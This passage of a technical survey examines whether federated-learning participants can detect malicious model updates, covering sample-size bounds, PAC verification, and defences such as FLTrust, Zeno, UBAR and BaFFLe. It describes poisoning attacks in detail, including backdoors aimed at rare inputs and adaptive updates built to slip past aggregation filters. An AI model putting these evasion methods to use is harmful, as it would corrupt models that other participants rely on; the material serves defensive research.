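| Current | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 11% | 5% | 8% | +1 | −2 |
| Malicious | 8% | 100% | 54% | −2 | +44 |

The participant rejects the honest model, which would have halved its errors on the digits it lacks, and accepts the malicious one, which misclassifies all of those digits. ERR would have the same problem, since leaving out an update does not give the participant test images of the missing digits.

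A better way of interpreting the test results would not help either, because any test that uses only a model's outputs on the local images gives the same score to two models whose outputs on those images are identical. An attacker who knows which digits the participant lacks can send a model that behaves well on the local images and fails on all others, and the participant can only guess whether it is malicious. Testing on unrepresentative data therefore cannot guarantee robustness, though it will still catch some attacks, such as one by a careless attacker who also damages the model's accuracy on the local threes.

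### Rare cases

A sample can cover every class and still miss a rare type of input. If a case has frequency p in the population, a test set of m independently drawn examples contains none with probability

(1 − p)ᵐ

If a condition affects one patient in a thousand, the probability that a clinic's 500 test records include no patient with the condition is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The clinic would need roughly 3,000 records to bring this probability below 5%.

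Having one such patient in the records isn't enough to expose a malicious update. If the update makes the model miss that patient, the error rate on 500 records rises by 0.2 percentage points, the same as for one ordinary patient. Honest updates can easily cause a change of that size.

More data does not fully solve the problem, because errors on a rare condition barely change the average error rate. A model that misdiagnoses every patient with this condition raises the error rate over the whole population by at most 0.1 percentage points. With a threshold of one percentage point, even a clinic with everyone's records would classify the update as benign.

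Attackers can deliberately target rare inputs. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes backdoors built from inputs whose probability is at most a small threshold. Because these inputs are rare, few honest updates correct errors on them, and few participants have an example to test. The attackers also don't have to send unusual-looking updates, because, as Lycklama and colleagues note, they can train on falsified examples and otherwise follow the protocol.

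Participants can cover more cases by testing together. In Andreina, Marson and colleagues' *BaFFLe* (2020), participants test the joint model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. They check the error rate for each class and raise a warning if it changes by more than a threshold. If the model starts to misclassify all of a small class, the error rate for that class jumps to 100%, although the overall rate barely changes. Separate error rates help less when the targeted inputs are a small part of a larger class, such as European-style sevens among all sevens.

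Suppose ten clinics, each with 500 records, vote on whether to accept a model that misdiagnoses a condition affecting one patient in a thousand. The probability that none of them has such a patient is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%, and on average about four of them have at least one. But if a single specialist hospital treats all these patients, only that hospital can detect the damage, and the model would be accepted under a rule that requires several votes to reject it. Lowering the requirement to one vote would let any attacker block training.

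The argument for Theorem VI.1 also does not cover voting. The R-IND game allows a participant to use side information, and other participants' votes carry information about their data, but the proof sketch considers only what P can learn from S. It therefore does not rule out that a group could check a model that no member could check alone, although the group would have to cope with dishonest votes.

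### Detection and learning potential on MNIST

Raynal and Troncoso tested how the quality of a participant's checks changes with the amount of data it has. Ten participants trained a small three-layer network on handwritten digits. Nine each held between 5% and 15% of the training images, split IID. The tenth used RD-SVM or ERR to judge the updates it received, and Raynal and Troncoso varied how much data it had.

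In one series, they added data by label. The test subject first had only zeros, then zeros and ones, and so on up to all ten digits. In the other, they added data by volume, from 0.1% of the training images, drawn evenly from all the digits, to 1%, 10%, and finally the whole set. They ran both series with the test subject as a peer and again with a server in its place.

For each amount of data, they compared the quality of the test subject's decisions with its learning potential, measured as a gain in accuracy. As the test subject's data grew, its learning potential fell and its decisions improved.

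When the test subject had 10% of the images, an even share for one of ten participants, it accepted 31.5% of harmful updates under RD-SVM and 36.9% under ERR. Raynal and Troncoso call these accepted updates "false positives" because the test subject wrongly classified them as benign. Deciding by coin toss would accept 50%, so the tests were useful but far from reliable.

When the participant's data grew by label, its decisions stayed poor for longer, then improved sharply once it had eight of the ten digits. When the data grew by volume, the decisions improved much more smoothly. This fits the missing-class example, because more images of digits the participant already has do not help it test updates on the digits it lacks.

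With only two digits, half of the updates that the test subject accepted were harmful. This is a share of the accepted updates, so it can't be compared with the 31.5% and 36.9%, which are shares of the harmful updates. If half of all incoming updates were harmful, a participant would get the same result by accepting all of them or a few at random.

The decisions never became perfect, even when the test subject had all the training images. Raynal and Troncoso computed the true scores on all of MNIST, which also includes validation images that no participant held.

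Similarly, a server whose test data did not represent the population made poor decisions, and one that could judge updates well had little to learn from them. Raynal and Troncoso point out that this holds whether the server gets its test data from participants, which reduces their privacy, or from public sources. Some purposes may not require much test data. In *VARS-FL* (2026), a few thousand examples, balanced across classes, were enough to select useful participants for training, though that work does not address attacks.

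### What the acceptance rates measure

All ten participants in this experiment were honest, but Raynal and Troncoso labeled an update "malicious" if its score on the full dataset was above the threshold. An honest participant can easily send such an update, for example when its latest training step happens to make the model slightly worse.

Under RD-SVM's threshold of zero, any update that raises the true loss is malicious, whether it raises it by 0.001 or by 2. An increase of 0.001 is hard to recognize but does almost no harm, while an increase of 2 is easy to recognize and could ruin the model. Both updates count equally in the acceptance rate. If most of the 31.5% raised the loss only slightly, accepting them would have done the participant very little harm.

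The rates therefore measure how often the filter misjudges updates, but not how much damage this causes. Measuring the damage would require adding up how much the accepted updates raised the loss, or comparing the final model with one trained only on benign updates.

Raynal and Troncoso expect that an attacker who designed updates to evade the test would get far more of them accepted. This follows from the missing-class example if the attacker knows which inputs the participant lacks. It is less clear when the participant has a small but balanced sample, because an update has to do noticeable harm to be worth sending, and such harm is easier to detect than the small differences between honest updates. The experiment included no attackers, so it cannot settle this.

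### Tests with attackers

Fang and colleagues tested ERR and its loss-based version with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, who trained a simple linear classifier on handwritten digits. The server's validation set had 100 randomly chosen images. The attackers designed their updates to defeat Krum in the first row of the table and the trimmed mean in the other two.

| Aggregation rule | Error without attack | Error under attack | With ERR | With the loss-based version |
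|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |

With about ten test images per digit, the loss-based version removed the attack's entire effect on the trimmed mean and the median. ERR did little for the trimmed mean and made the median worse. Fang and colleagues attribute such increases in error to the removal of honest updates.

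The size of the validation set may explain part of the difference. With 100 images, the error rate can only change in steps of one percentage point, and leaving out one update in a hundred will often not change it at all. Many updates then have the same score, so ERR has no good basis for choosing which to remove. The loss, by contrast, also reflects small changes in the model's confidence.

Krum's high error rates probably have another cause. The attack on Krum places malicious updates close together so that Krum selects one of them. If the server leaves that one out, Krum can select another almost identical one. Models A and B then perform equally badly, and the malicious update gets a score near zero. More test data would not fix this, because the comparison fails when attackers work together.

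Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each neighbor's model separately. In their scheme, UBAR, a participant first keeps the neighbors whose parameters are closest to its own. It then computes each remaining model's loss on a random batch of its own training examples and averages the models whose loss is no higher than its current model's. If there are none, it uses the neighbor's model with the lowest loss.

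That last rule matters because the participant tests on examples it also trains on. Its own model may have partly memorized these examples, giving it an unrealistically low loss on them and making honest neighbors look worse than they are.

Guo and colleagues trained image classifiers in a network of 30 honest participants, then added attackers, up to half of the total. Each of UBAR's tests used a batch of 256 images. UBAR withstood random updates, updates with reversed signs and a coordinated attack designed to escape distance filters. When half of the network was malicious, versions of Krum, the median and two other distance-based or trimming rules all failed against the sign-reversal and coordinated attacks. UBAR's aggregation took 0.55 seconds per round, compared with 0.05 for plain averaging and 4.36 for the Krum variant, which compares every pair of neighbors.

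Raynal and Troncoso did not study aggregators that combine distance and behavior, as UBAR does, but they expect such combinations to face the same conflict, because neither kind of check makes up for the flaws of the other. UBAR's results do not directly contradict this expectation, because Guo and colleagues assume that all participants draw their data from the same distribution, which makes each batch a small but fair sample of the whole task. Testing whether UBAR's participants could both check updates and benefit from them would require measuring the accuracy each could reach by training alone and repeating the attacks with participants who lack some of the classes.

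## Whether checking a model needs as much data as training one

Both of Raynal and Troncoso's theorems connect a participant's ability to judge updates with its ability to train a good model on its own. Theorem V.1 assumes a filter that is right about every possible update, and the proof sketch of Theorem VI.1 assumes a sample on which every model's measured loss is close to its true loss. In an actual training run, a participant only has to judge the updates it receives, which can take far less data than training.

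### Estimating one model's error

Suppose a participant has m labeled examples, drawn independently from the population D, and receives a model h from someone who knows nothing about those examples. Let L(h) be the model's true error rate and L_S(h) the share of the m examples it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

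P(|L_S(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

If the participant tolerates a probability δ of being off by ε or more, it can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for the sample size:

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, so m = ln(40)/0.005, or about 740 examples. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so about 740 examples are enough for a model of any size.

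When the participant checks k models on the same examples, the probability that at least one estimate is off is at most k times as large, so the required sample size becomes ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²). Because k is inside the logarithm, checking more models requires few additional examples.

| Models checked | Examples needed for ±5 points | Examples needed for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 18,400 |
| 1,000 | 2,100 | 53,000 |
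| 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 87,500 |

In Raynal and Troncoso's experiment with 20 participants, each member of the fully connected network received 19 updates per round for 50 rounds, or 950 in total. About 2,100 test images would have been enough to check them all to within 5 points, provided the senders learned nothing about those images during training.

Checking a model more precisely takes much more data. Halving ε quadruples the sample, and the error in a behavior-based score can be up to twice ε. This may explain much of the poor filtering that Raynal and Troncoso measured. Their test subject with 10% of the MNIST training images had about 6,000 images, which the formula translates to an accuracy of ±1.8 points per model. Late in training, an honest update may well change the error rate by less than that, but an update that raised it by 10 points would still be easy to catch.

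### Learning, and judging every model at once

The amount of data needed for learning depends on how flexible the class of models is. For classifiers that answer yes or no, the standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d such that the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points (not all on one line) in all eight possible ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Flat boundaries in a space with p dimensions have a VC dimension of p + 1, which is 785 for digit images with 784 pixels.

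Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, restate the classical result that finding a model within ε of the best in its class takes a number of examples of the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

With d = 785 and ε = 0.05, d/ε² is 314,000, up to a constant factor. The same expression, also up to a constant, gives the sample size needed to measure every model in the class to within ε at once. Such a sample is the representative sample in the proof sketch of Theorem VI.1. Raynal and Troncoso are therefore right that a participant who has one can also learn alone, but a participant can judge a thousand updates correctly without one.

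Suppose the population consists of 10,000 equally common inputs and the class can label them in any way, so that d = 10,000. A sample of 740 draws contains about 710 different inputs. Some model in the class is right on all of these and wrong on the other 9,290, so its measured error is zero and its true error is 93%. The sample is therefore not representative, and a participant that trained by minimizing the measured error could end up with exactly this model. But an attacker who does not know which inputs are in the sample cannot pick out that model. For any model the attacker sends, the measured error will be within 5 percentage points of the true error with 95% probability.

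The participant therefore has to keep its test examples separate from its training data. In RD-SVM, each participant tests received models on the same examples it trains on. Its neighbors mix its trained model into their own, so the models they send back depend on its test examples, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies.

The gap between 740 and 314,000 also overstates the practical difference, because d/ε² is the sample size needed for the least favorable population. Neural networks with more parameters than training images can still classify new digits well. On an easy task, a sample big enough for testing might be nearly big enough for training. Raynal and Troncoso's conclusion would then hold, even though the general argument for it does not. Settling this for a given task requires plotting the accuracy of local-only training against the amount of local data, to see how much accuracy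 is still missing once there is enough data for reliable checks.

### Verifying that a model is nearly the best

In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) gives the example of a seller who asks a million dollars for a model with 80% accuracy. A buyer can check that accuracy with 740 examples of its own. It is harder to decide whether to accept the offer, because 80% may be close to the best achievable on the task or far below it.

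Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PAC (probably approximately correct) verification for this problem. A verifier with a small sample exchanges messages with a prover who claims to have found a good model, and then either outputs a model or rejects. Let L(H) be the lowest error rate of any model in a class H. They require two properties to hold for every possible population.

- Completeness: with an honest prover, the verifier outputs a model with an error of at most L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
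- Soundness: a dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, gets the verifier to output a worse model with probability at most δ.

The L-EUF game sets nearly the same target for the model but gives the player no prover to help.

If the best model in the class makes almost no errors, the verifier only has to check that the proposed model makes few, which takes on the order of 1/ε² examples however large d is. Otherwise it needs evidence that no other model does much better, which a prover can help provide. For example, the models in a class might predict a disease whenever a blood value is above some cutoff. The prover claims that 10% of all patients are ill with a value below 3, and that another 10% are healthy with a value above 5. A cutoff of 3 or higher misses everyone in the first group, and a lower one wrongly flags everyone in the second, so every cutoff has an error rate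 of at least 10%. To confirm this, the verifier only has to estimate the two percentages.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models made of d such cutoffs side by side, with VC dimension d. The prover now sends d pairs of groups, and the verifier tests the whole list against roughly √d examples, while learning takes on the order of d. The verifier needs fewer examples because it can detect a false claim from how often outcomes repeat. If a prover claims that 10,000 outcomes are equally likely when only half of them ever occur, 500 draws will contain about 25 matching pairs instead of the expected 12. Identifying which 5,000 outcomes occur would take thousands of draws.

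This protocol's guarantee is weaker than the definition above requires, since the model's error may be as high as 2L(H) + ε. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2023) removed the factor of 2 for a related class, unions of d intervals, using on the order of √d/ε^2.5 samples. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) reduced this to the order of √d/ε².

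No protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Mutreja and Shafer prove that for every class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs on the order of √d/ε² examples. They take d inputs that the class can label in any way, and compare completely random labels, for which no model beats 50% accuracy, with slightly predictable ones. The verifier must tell these cases apart, and an earlier result in statistics shows that this takes that many examples. For d = 10,000, verification therefore needs at least about a hundredth as many examples as learning, ignoring constants.

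For some classes of models, checking a model takes almost as much data as training one. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every model answers "no" on exactly half of the possible inputs. In the hard case the correct answer is always "yes", so the best model is the one whose "no" answers fall on the rarest inputs. To confirm that a model does this, the verifier must learn so much about which inputs are rare that it needs about as many examples as a learner, up to a logarithmic factor.

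These lower bounds do not contradict the figure of 740, because they concern whether a model is nearly the best in its class. A behavior-based aggregator tests only whether a model is worse than the current one, which needs less data. But this test also accepts models that contribute nothing. Suppose a participant's model has an error rate of 15%, and honest collaboration would bring it down to 5%. Attackers who keep sending models with an error rate of 15% will pass every check. They do not make the participant's model worse, but a participant that relied on them would miss out on the improvement.

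### Savings beyond intervals

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) studies functions that depend on only k of n yes/no features, where the k relevant features are unknown. The learner it uses needs a number of examples that grows with log n. With a prover's help, the number of examples the verifier needs depends on k and the desired accuracy but not on n.

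Bun and colleagues' protocol for unions of k separate rectangles, in any fixed number of dimensions, shows that the saving can be small. The amount of data the verifier needs grows as k^(6/7) times a power of log k. For k = 10 million, k^(6/7) is one million, a tenth of k, but in two dimensions the logarithmic factor is about 260 (with natural logarithms), which more than cancels that tenfold saving. The protocol needs less data than learning only for much larger k, and the amount it needs also rises steeply as ε shrinks.

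Most methods for training neural networks have no proof that they find a nearly optimal model. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also define verification relative to a particular algorithm, where the output may be at most ε worse than what that algorithm achieves on average. They give a protocol for algorithms that use data only through batches of averages. If the averages in each batch divide the population into s groups, the number of examples the verifier needs grows with √s, while the number needed to run the algorithm on random examples grows with s. A gradient is also a list of averages, but the values being averaged differ for almost every input, so s would be about as large as the number of possible inputs and the protocol would be of little use.

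Checking a claimed mean can take less data than estimating it, even without a prover. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a result by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart on normally distributed vectors with n coordinates. Estimating the mean to within ε takes on the order of n/ε² samples, but testing whether a given point is the mean or is more than ε away from it takes on the order of √n/ε². With a million coordinates, testing takes about a thousandth as many samples. However, honest updates in collaborative learning come from different data distributions, so they have no single correct mean to test against.

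### Provers and ordinary participants

A prover has to support its claim with evidence. In the protocol for unions of intervals, the prover sends a summary of the whole population, divided into about d/ε small intervals. The verifier tests the summary against its own sample and can then use it to work out how good the best model is. A participant in collaborative learning sends only an update, which contains no such evidence. Supplying such evidence would reveal a good deal about the participant's data, which collaborative training is supposed to keep private.

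Gur and colleagues give a more general protocol that works for any finite class, as long as each input has one correct label. It has the same drawback in the other direction.

1. The verifier draws on the order of d/ε² examples but needs labels for only (8/ε) · ln(2/δ) of them. It shuffles them all and sends them to the prover without labels.
2. The prover labels every example and proposes a model.
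3. The verifier rejects if any of the labels it already knows is wrong.
4. The prover then proves that no model in the class fits the labeled examples much better.

With ε and δ at 0.05, the verifier needs about 590 labels. If more than 0.6% of the prover's labels are wrong, the verifier will detect this with a probability of at least 97.5%, because the prover cannot tell which examples are the test cases. The protocol would suit a clinic with many scans and few confirmed diagnoses, but the clinic would have to send its scans to someone it doesn't trust. The prover's work also grows with the number of models in the class, which makes the protocol infeasible for neural networks.

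*Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) raises the concern that a prover may disclose large parts of a valuable dataset to one customer after another, and develops zero-knowledge versions of such proofs to protect the prover's data. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar division of labor to testing a model. The prover runs most of the evaluations, and the verifier uses data it obtained independently to catch false results.

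Cryptographic proofs can show that a participant ran the training program correctly, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these proofs do not guarantee the quality of the training data. An attacker could run the program correctly on falsified examples and still pass verification.

### Gaps in the test sample

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the population from which the examples come. Suppose a clinic's records cover conditions that make up 80% of all cases, and a model gets 10% of 740 records wrong. Its error rate on those conditions is between 5% and 15%, but its error rate on the other 20% of cases could be anything, so its overall error rate could be as low as 4% or as high as 32%. If the model got 10% of a million records from the same clinic wrong, the range would still be 8% to 28%. Raynal and Troncoso's conclusion therefore applies to a participant whose sample, like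 the clinic's, lacks part of the population. A participant with a small, balanced sample may be able to check updates and still have much to learn.

Even with a balanced sample, a targeted attack may hardly change the average error rate. The participant could measure the error rate separately for a subgroup, as BaFFLe does for each class, but an estimate within 5 points needs 740 examples of that subgroup. For a condition that affects one patient in a thousand, that requires about 740,000 records. Detecting a complete failure requires fewer records. A set of 10,000 would include about ten such patients, and a participant who checked that condition would notice if the model misdiagnosed all ten.

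An attacker can choose a subgroup that nobody thought of, so a participant guarding against this would have to measure the error rate on every subgroup an attacker might choose. That again requires uniform accuracy, this time over subgroups instead of models. Bun and colleagues study the related problem of deciding from samples whether the patients with a disease differ from the general population in some way that a small decision tree can describe. The same kind of test could be used to find a subgroup that is overrepresented among a model's errors. On the order of d/ε² examples are enough, where d is now the VC dimension of the set of rules that describe subgroups. Bun and colleagues also prove that if the rules can still fit random labels on m examples noticeably better than chance, a test needs at least on the order of √m examples. Searching for unknown subgroups with high error rates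 can therefore take almost as much data as learning the rules that describe them, and it will not reveal a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the data.

### When attackers learn from decisions

All the sample sizes for checking several models assume that nobody chooses an update based on earlier test results. In training over many rounds, attackers may be able to do this, because a neighbor's next model can show whether the neighbor accepted their last update. Each decision gives them a little information about the test data. The field of adaptive data analysis studies this problem.

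The following example shows how much an attacker can gain from learning which models a participant accepts. The participant has 740 test examples for a yes/no task and accepts any model that gets at least half of them right. The attacker sends 1,000 models that each assign fixed random answers to all inputs. Their true accuracy is 50%, but about half score slightly higher on the test examples by chance and are accepted. The attacker reverses the answers of the rejected models and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. After the reversals, the models beat 50% on the test examples by about 1.5 percentage points on average, and the vote adds these small advantages together. The combined model will get about 82% of the test examples right, but its accuracy on new inputs will still be about 50%.

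In general, after k such attempts against m test examples, the expected measured accuracy is about

Φ(√(2k / (πm)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two attackers who each send one update per round for 50 rounds have 100 attempts, enough for a measured accuracy of about 62%. With 10,000 test examples, even 1,000 attempts would only reach 60%. A small group of attackers in a short training run therefore gains a limited amount this way, and exploiting a class missing from the participant's data would usually be easier.

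A participant can allow for adaptive attackers by using a larger sample. Each update may depend on all earlier decisions, so the number of possible models to test doubles with every decision, reaching about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ over 1,000 checks. For that many models, the formula for k models gives a sample of about 139,000 instead of 2,100. This is a safe upper limit, so a smaller sample might be enough.

If rejections are rare, they carry most of the information. If the participant switches to fresh test data after the sixth rejection, far fewer sequences of decisions are possible, and the same calculation gives about 7,700 examples per test set. But attackers could then send obviously bad updates to use up the participant's data. To prevent this, the participant would have to exclude senders after a rejection, which might also exclude honest ones. The approach does not suit ERR, because ERR removes f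 updates in every round.

Another option is to make the decisions less informative. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) identifies two ways a verifier can leak information about its sample: through its messages to the prover and through its decision to accept or reject. The paper studies proofs under differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the probability of an outcome, usually by adding random noise. A differentially private filter would decide borderline cases partly at random, so it would make more mistakes on updates close to the threshold. Noise in the decisions would not protect test examples that the participant also trains on, because its updates would still carry information about them.

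## Using a small trusted dataset as the reference

A participant that tests updates on its own data may lack the inputs an attacker targets. In federated learning, the server can instead collect a small, clean dataset that covers the whole task and judge all updates against it. Raynal and Troncoso claim that whoever can recognize malicious updates has little to learn from the others. This trusted dataset is a counterexample if it is large enough to filter updates but too small to train a good model.

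### How FLTrust weighs updates

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train alongside the participants. Each round has five steps.

1. The server sends out the current model, and each participant i trains it and returns an update gᵢ, the resulting change in the parameters.
2. The server trains the same model on its trusted dataset, which gives its own update g₀.
3. It computes the cosine of the angle between each gᵢ and g₀, written cᵢ. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
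4. It gives each update a trust score of max(0, cᵢ), so an update that points away from g₀ counts for nothing.
5. It rescales every update to the length of g₀, averages them with the trust scores as weights, and moves the model by a multiple of the result.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). Two honest participants send (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), which the server scores 0.8 and 0.6. One attacker sends (−50, 0), which the server scores 0. Another sends (60, 80), which the server shortens to (0.6, 0.8) and scores 0.6. The average weighted by these scores is (0.68, 0.24), compared with about (0.71, 0) without the attackers.

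The attackers cannot turn the model against the server's direction, g₀, because every update with nonzero weight points at least partly that way, but they can push the model sideways. An update at an angle φ to g₀ has a weight of cos φ and a sideways part proportional to sin φ, so its sideways push is proportional to the product of the two, which is largest at 45°. In a model with thousands of parameters, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to g₀, so attackers have many sideways directions to choose from.

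FLTrust's cutoff is equivalent to a distance filter. If updates have length 1, an update whose cosine similarity to the server's update is c lies at a straight-line distance of √(2 − 2c) from it, so rejecting updates with c ≤ 0 means rejecting those at a distance of √2 or more. Theorem V.1 concerns only perfect filters, so it does not rule out this filter working well.

### The trusted set alone, and with help

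Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on small image and sensor datasets with 100 trusted examples, drawn at random from the same data as the participants' examples. A fifth of the participants were malicious. Some trained on wrong labels or used attacks designed against Krum and the trimmed mean. In an adaptive attack designed against FLTrust itself, the attackers knew all the honest updates and the server's update, and repeatedly adjusted their own updates to push the aggregate as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise take.

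The table gives error rates, and the last two columns show the highest rate under any of these attacks. In the non-IID digit data, half of the images of each digit went to one group of ten participants.

| Task | Plain average, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Median, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, IID | 4% | 4% | 4% | 13% |
| Digits, non-IID | 4% | 5% | 6% | 90% |
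| Clothing images | 10% | 11% | 14% | 27% |
| Color photographs | 16% | 18% | 20% | 82% |
| Phone motion sensors | 3% | 4% | 5% | 13% |
| Tissue images | 10% | 10% | 13% | 47% |

Cao and colleagues also trained a model on the trusted set alone for the non-IID digits, and it misclassified 21% of the test images. FLTrust, which also used the participants' updates, had an error rate of 6% under the worst attack. Plain averaging without attackers had an error rate of 4%, so collaboration could have lowered the server's error rate by about 17 percentage points, and FLTrust achieved 15 points of that reduction.

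This result is the counterexample because the server could not train a good model alone, but it could limit the attackers' influence enough to benefit from the other participants. Each participant had about 600 images, six times as many as the server. This comparison measures the accuracy of the final model, unlike the acceptance rates in Raynal and Troncoso's MNIST experiment.

The 21% comes from only one baseline on an easy task. Better use of the 100 images, such as adding shifted and rotated copies, might have reduced it. Cao and colleagues do not give this figure for the other tasks. A network trained on a hundred color photographs, ten per class, is unlikely to reach the 80% accuracy that FLTrust kept under attack, so the gap on that task may well be larger.

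The attacks used in the tests are limited too. The adaptive attack maximizes the damage in a single round, but small shifts can accumulate over many rounds. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. Their backdoor attack succeeded on at most 3% of the targeted inputs, but it works by multiplying the malicious updates by the number of participants, which FLTrust's rescaling cancels. An attacker who targets rare inputs over many rounds, using updates of ordinary length, would be a harder test.

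FLTrust kept its accuracy on the non-IID digits against the older attacks even when 90% of the participants were malicious. It could withstand the adaptive attack with up to about 40% to 60% malicious participants, depending on the task.

### When the trusted set is biased

Cao and colleagues then drew a growing share of the 100 trusted examples from one class and spread the rest over the others. With ten equally common classes, a 10% share is balanced, and random guessing gives a 90% error rate.

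| Share from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (non-IID), no attack | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 80% |
| Digits (non-IID), adaptive attack | 6% | 8% | 13% | 90% | 90% |
| Clothing, no attack | 11% | 12% | 15% | 16% | 90% |
| Clothing, adaptive attack | 14% | 16% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Photographs, no attack | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| Photographs, adaptive attack | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |

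FLTrust tolerates a trusted dataset that is moderately biased toward one class. With more bias, on images of digits and clothing, it loses robustness to attack well before it loses accuracy without attackers. When 80% of the trusted digits come from one class, the server still has about two examples of each of the other digits. This is enough to learn from honest participants with an error rate of 11%, but the adaptive attack makes the model useless. An operator who checked only the accuracy without attackers would not notice the danger.

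The last column is the closest to the case of a participant whose data lack most of the task, and there FLTrust fails even when nobody is malicious. Raynal and Troncoso's argument holds in this case, because a server whose trusted data contain only one class needs the other participants most but cannot evaluate their updates. The table does not cover a trusted set that is balanced except for one or two missing classes, which is probably the more common problem in practice.

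Cao and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is much weaker than their experimental results. It bounds the distance between the final model and the best one for any number of attackers, assuming that the loss has a single, well-defined minimum and all data are IID. The bound grows roughly with √(d/m), where d is the number of parameters and m the number of trusted examples. With 100,000 parameters and 100 examples, this factor is about 32, and reducing it to 1 would take 100,000 examples. A guarantee that holds for any number of attackers can't be stronger than the trusted data alone would allow, because if every participant is malicious, those data are all the server has. The experiments did better because most participants were honest.

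### Zeno's server has all the data

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, judge updates by behavior. The server draws a few examples and gives an update u the score

f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where f is the average loss on those examples, x the current parameters, γ the step size and ρ a small penalty on long updates. If an update lowers the loss from 0.90 to 0.85 and has a penalty of 0.01, its score is 0.04. The server discards the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. Because it ranks updates by their effect and not by their similarity to the majority, attackers can outnumber honest participants, provided that b is at least the number of attackers.

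Xie and colleagues tested Zeno by training an image classifier on color photographs with 20 participants, using four images per round to score updates. When eight participants trained on wrong labels, Zeno did about as well as Krum. When twelve sent gradients with reversed signs, plain averaging, the median and Krum all failed, and the classifier kept improving only with Zeno. It also improved with Zeno when participants had different data. None of these attacks targeted Zeno's scoring rule.

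The server used four trusted images at a time and drew new ones every round, or 100 in each pass through the training data. In the test with different data for each participant, the server had access to the entire dataset, so its learning potential was zero and it distributed the work to save computing time. Xie and colleagues do not report a model trained by the server alone. Zeno is useful for sharing computation, but these results do not show whether a server with little data can protect itself.

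Xie and colleagues also conclude from their convergence proof that a single example per round would be enough in theory. The proof averages over the server's examples as if they did not affect which updates are chosen, but they do. Suppose the model is a single number, half of the population lies at +1 and half at −1, and the loss is half the squared distance between the model and an example. The best model is 0, with an average loss of 0.5. If the server draws an example at +1, a malicious update that moves the model to +1 lowers the measured loss to 0. The server therefore ranks it above an honest update that leaves the model at 0, even though the malicious update doubles the average loss over the population.

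With one honest participant and two attackers, one aiming at +1 and the other at −1, the single update the server keeps would always be an attacker's. With four examples per round, these attackers would win only when all four lie on the same side, which happens in one round out of eight, although smaller moves could succeed more often. Zeno draws the examples after the updates arrive, which prevents attackers from tailoring an update to them but does not solve this problem.

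### A short list of candidates

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced semi-verified learning, a theoretical model that makes the roles of trusted and untrusted data more precise. The learner has a large dataset of which only a fraction α is genuine. The rest can be anything, including data chosen by an attacker who has seen the genuine part. The learner also has a few verified examples from the same distribution as the genuine data.

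If at most half of the untrusted data is genuine (α ≤ 1/2), that data alone cannot give a single reliable answer. For example, half of the data might have a mean of 0, and the other half might be an exact copy shifted by 100. Nothing in the data indicates which half is genuine, but a learner can output both means, 0 and 100. In list-decodable learning, which generalizes this approach, the learner outputs a short list of candidates, at least one of which must be close to the truth, and verified examples then help it choose among them.

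Charikar and colleagues prove that for estimating a mean in d dimensions, a list whose length is proportional to 1/α is enough. If σ² bounds the variance of the genuine data in every direction, the best candidate has an error of at most a constant times

σ · √(log(2/α)/α)

This requires at least d/α data points in total. Once α reaches 0.51, the list needs only one candidate. Choosing from a list of m candidates takes on the order of log m verified examples.

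The formula for the error does not include the number of dimensions. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 1 and α = 0.2, and the learner has 100 verified examples. If the genuine data vary equally in all directions, the mean of the verified examples alone will typically be off by √(10,000/100) = 10. The formula gives about 3.4, times the unspecified constant. To choose between two candidates, the learner only needs the average of the verified examples along the line connecting the candidates, and that average is off by about 0.1. The learner can therefore choose between two well-separated candidates with far fewer examples than it would need to estimate all 10,000 coordinates.

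This is a theoretical counterpart to the FLTrust result, but the guarantees are loose. The error bound does not shrink as the amount of untrusted data grows. The 2025 paper *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* points out that the low accuracy of the lists produced by earlier methods carries over to semi-verified learning, and it cites the best achievable error in that setting as a question other researchers had left open.

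Charikar and colleagues call their bound essentially vacuous for a linear classifier with logistic loss. The bound allows an excess loss on the order of 1/√α, which is at least 1, while a model with all parameters at zero has a loss of only ln 2, or about 0.69.

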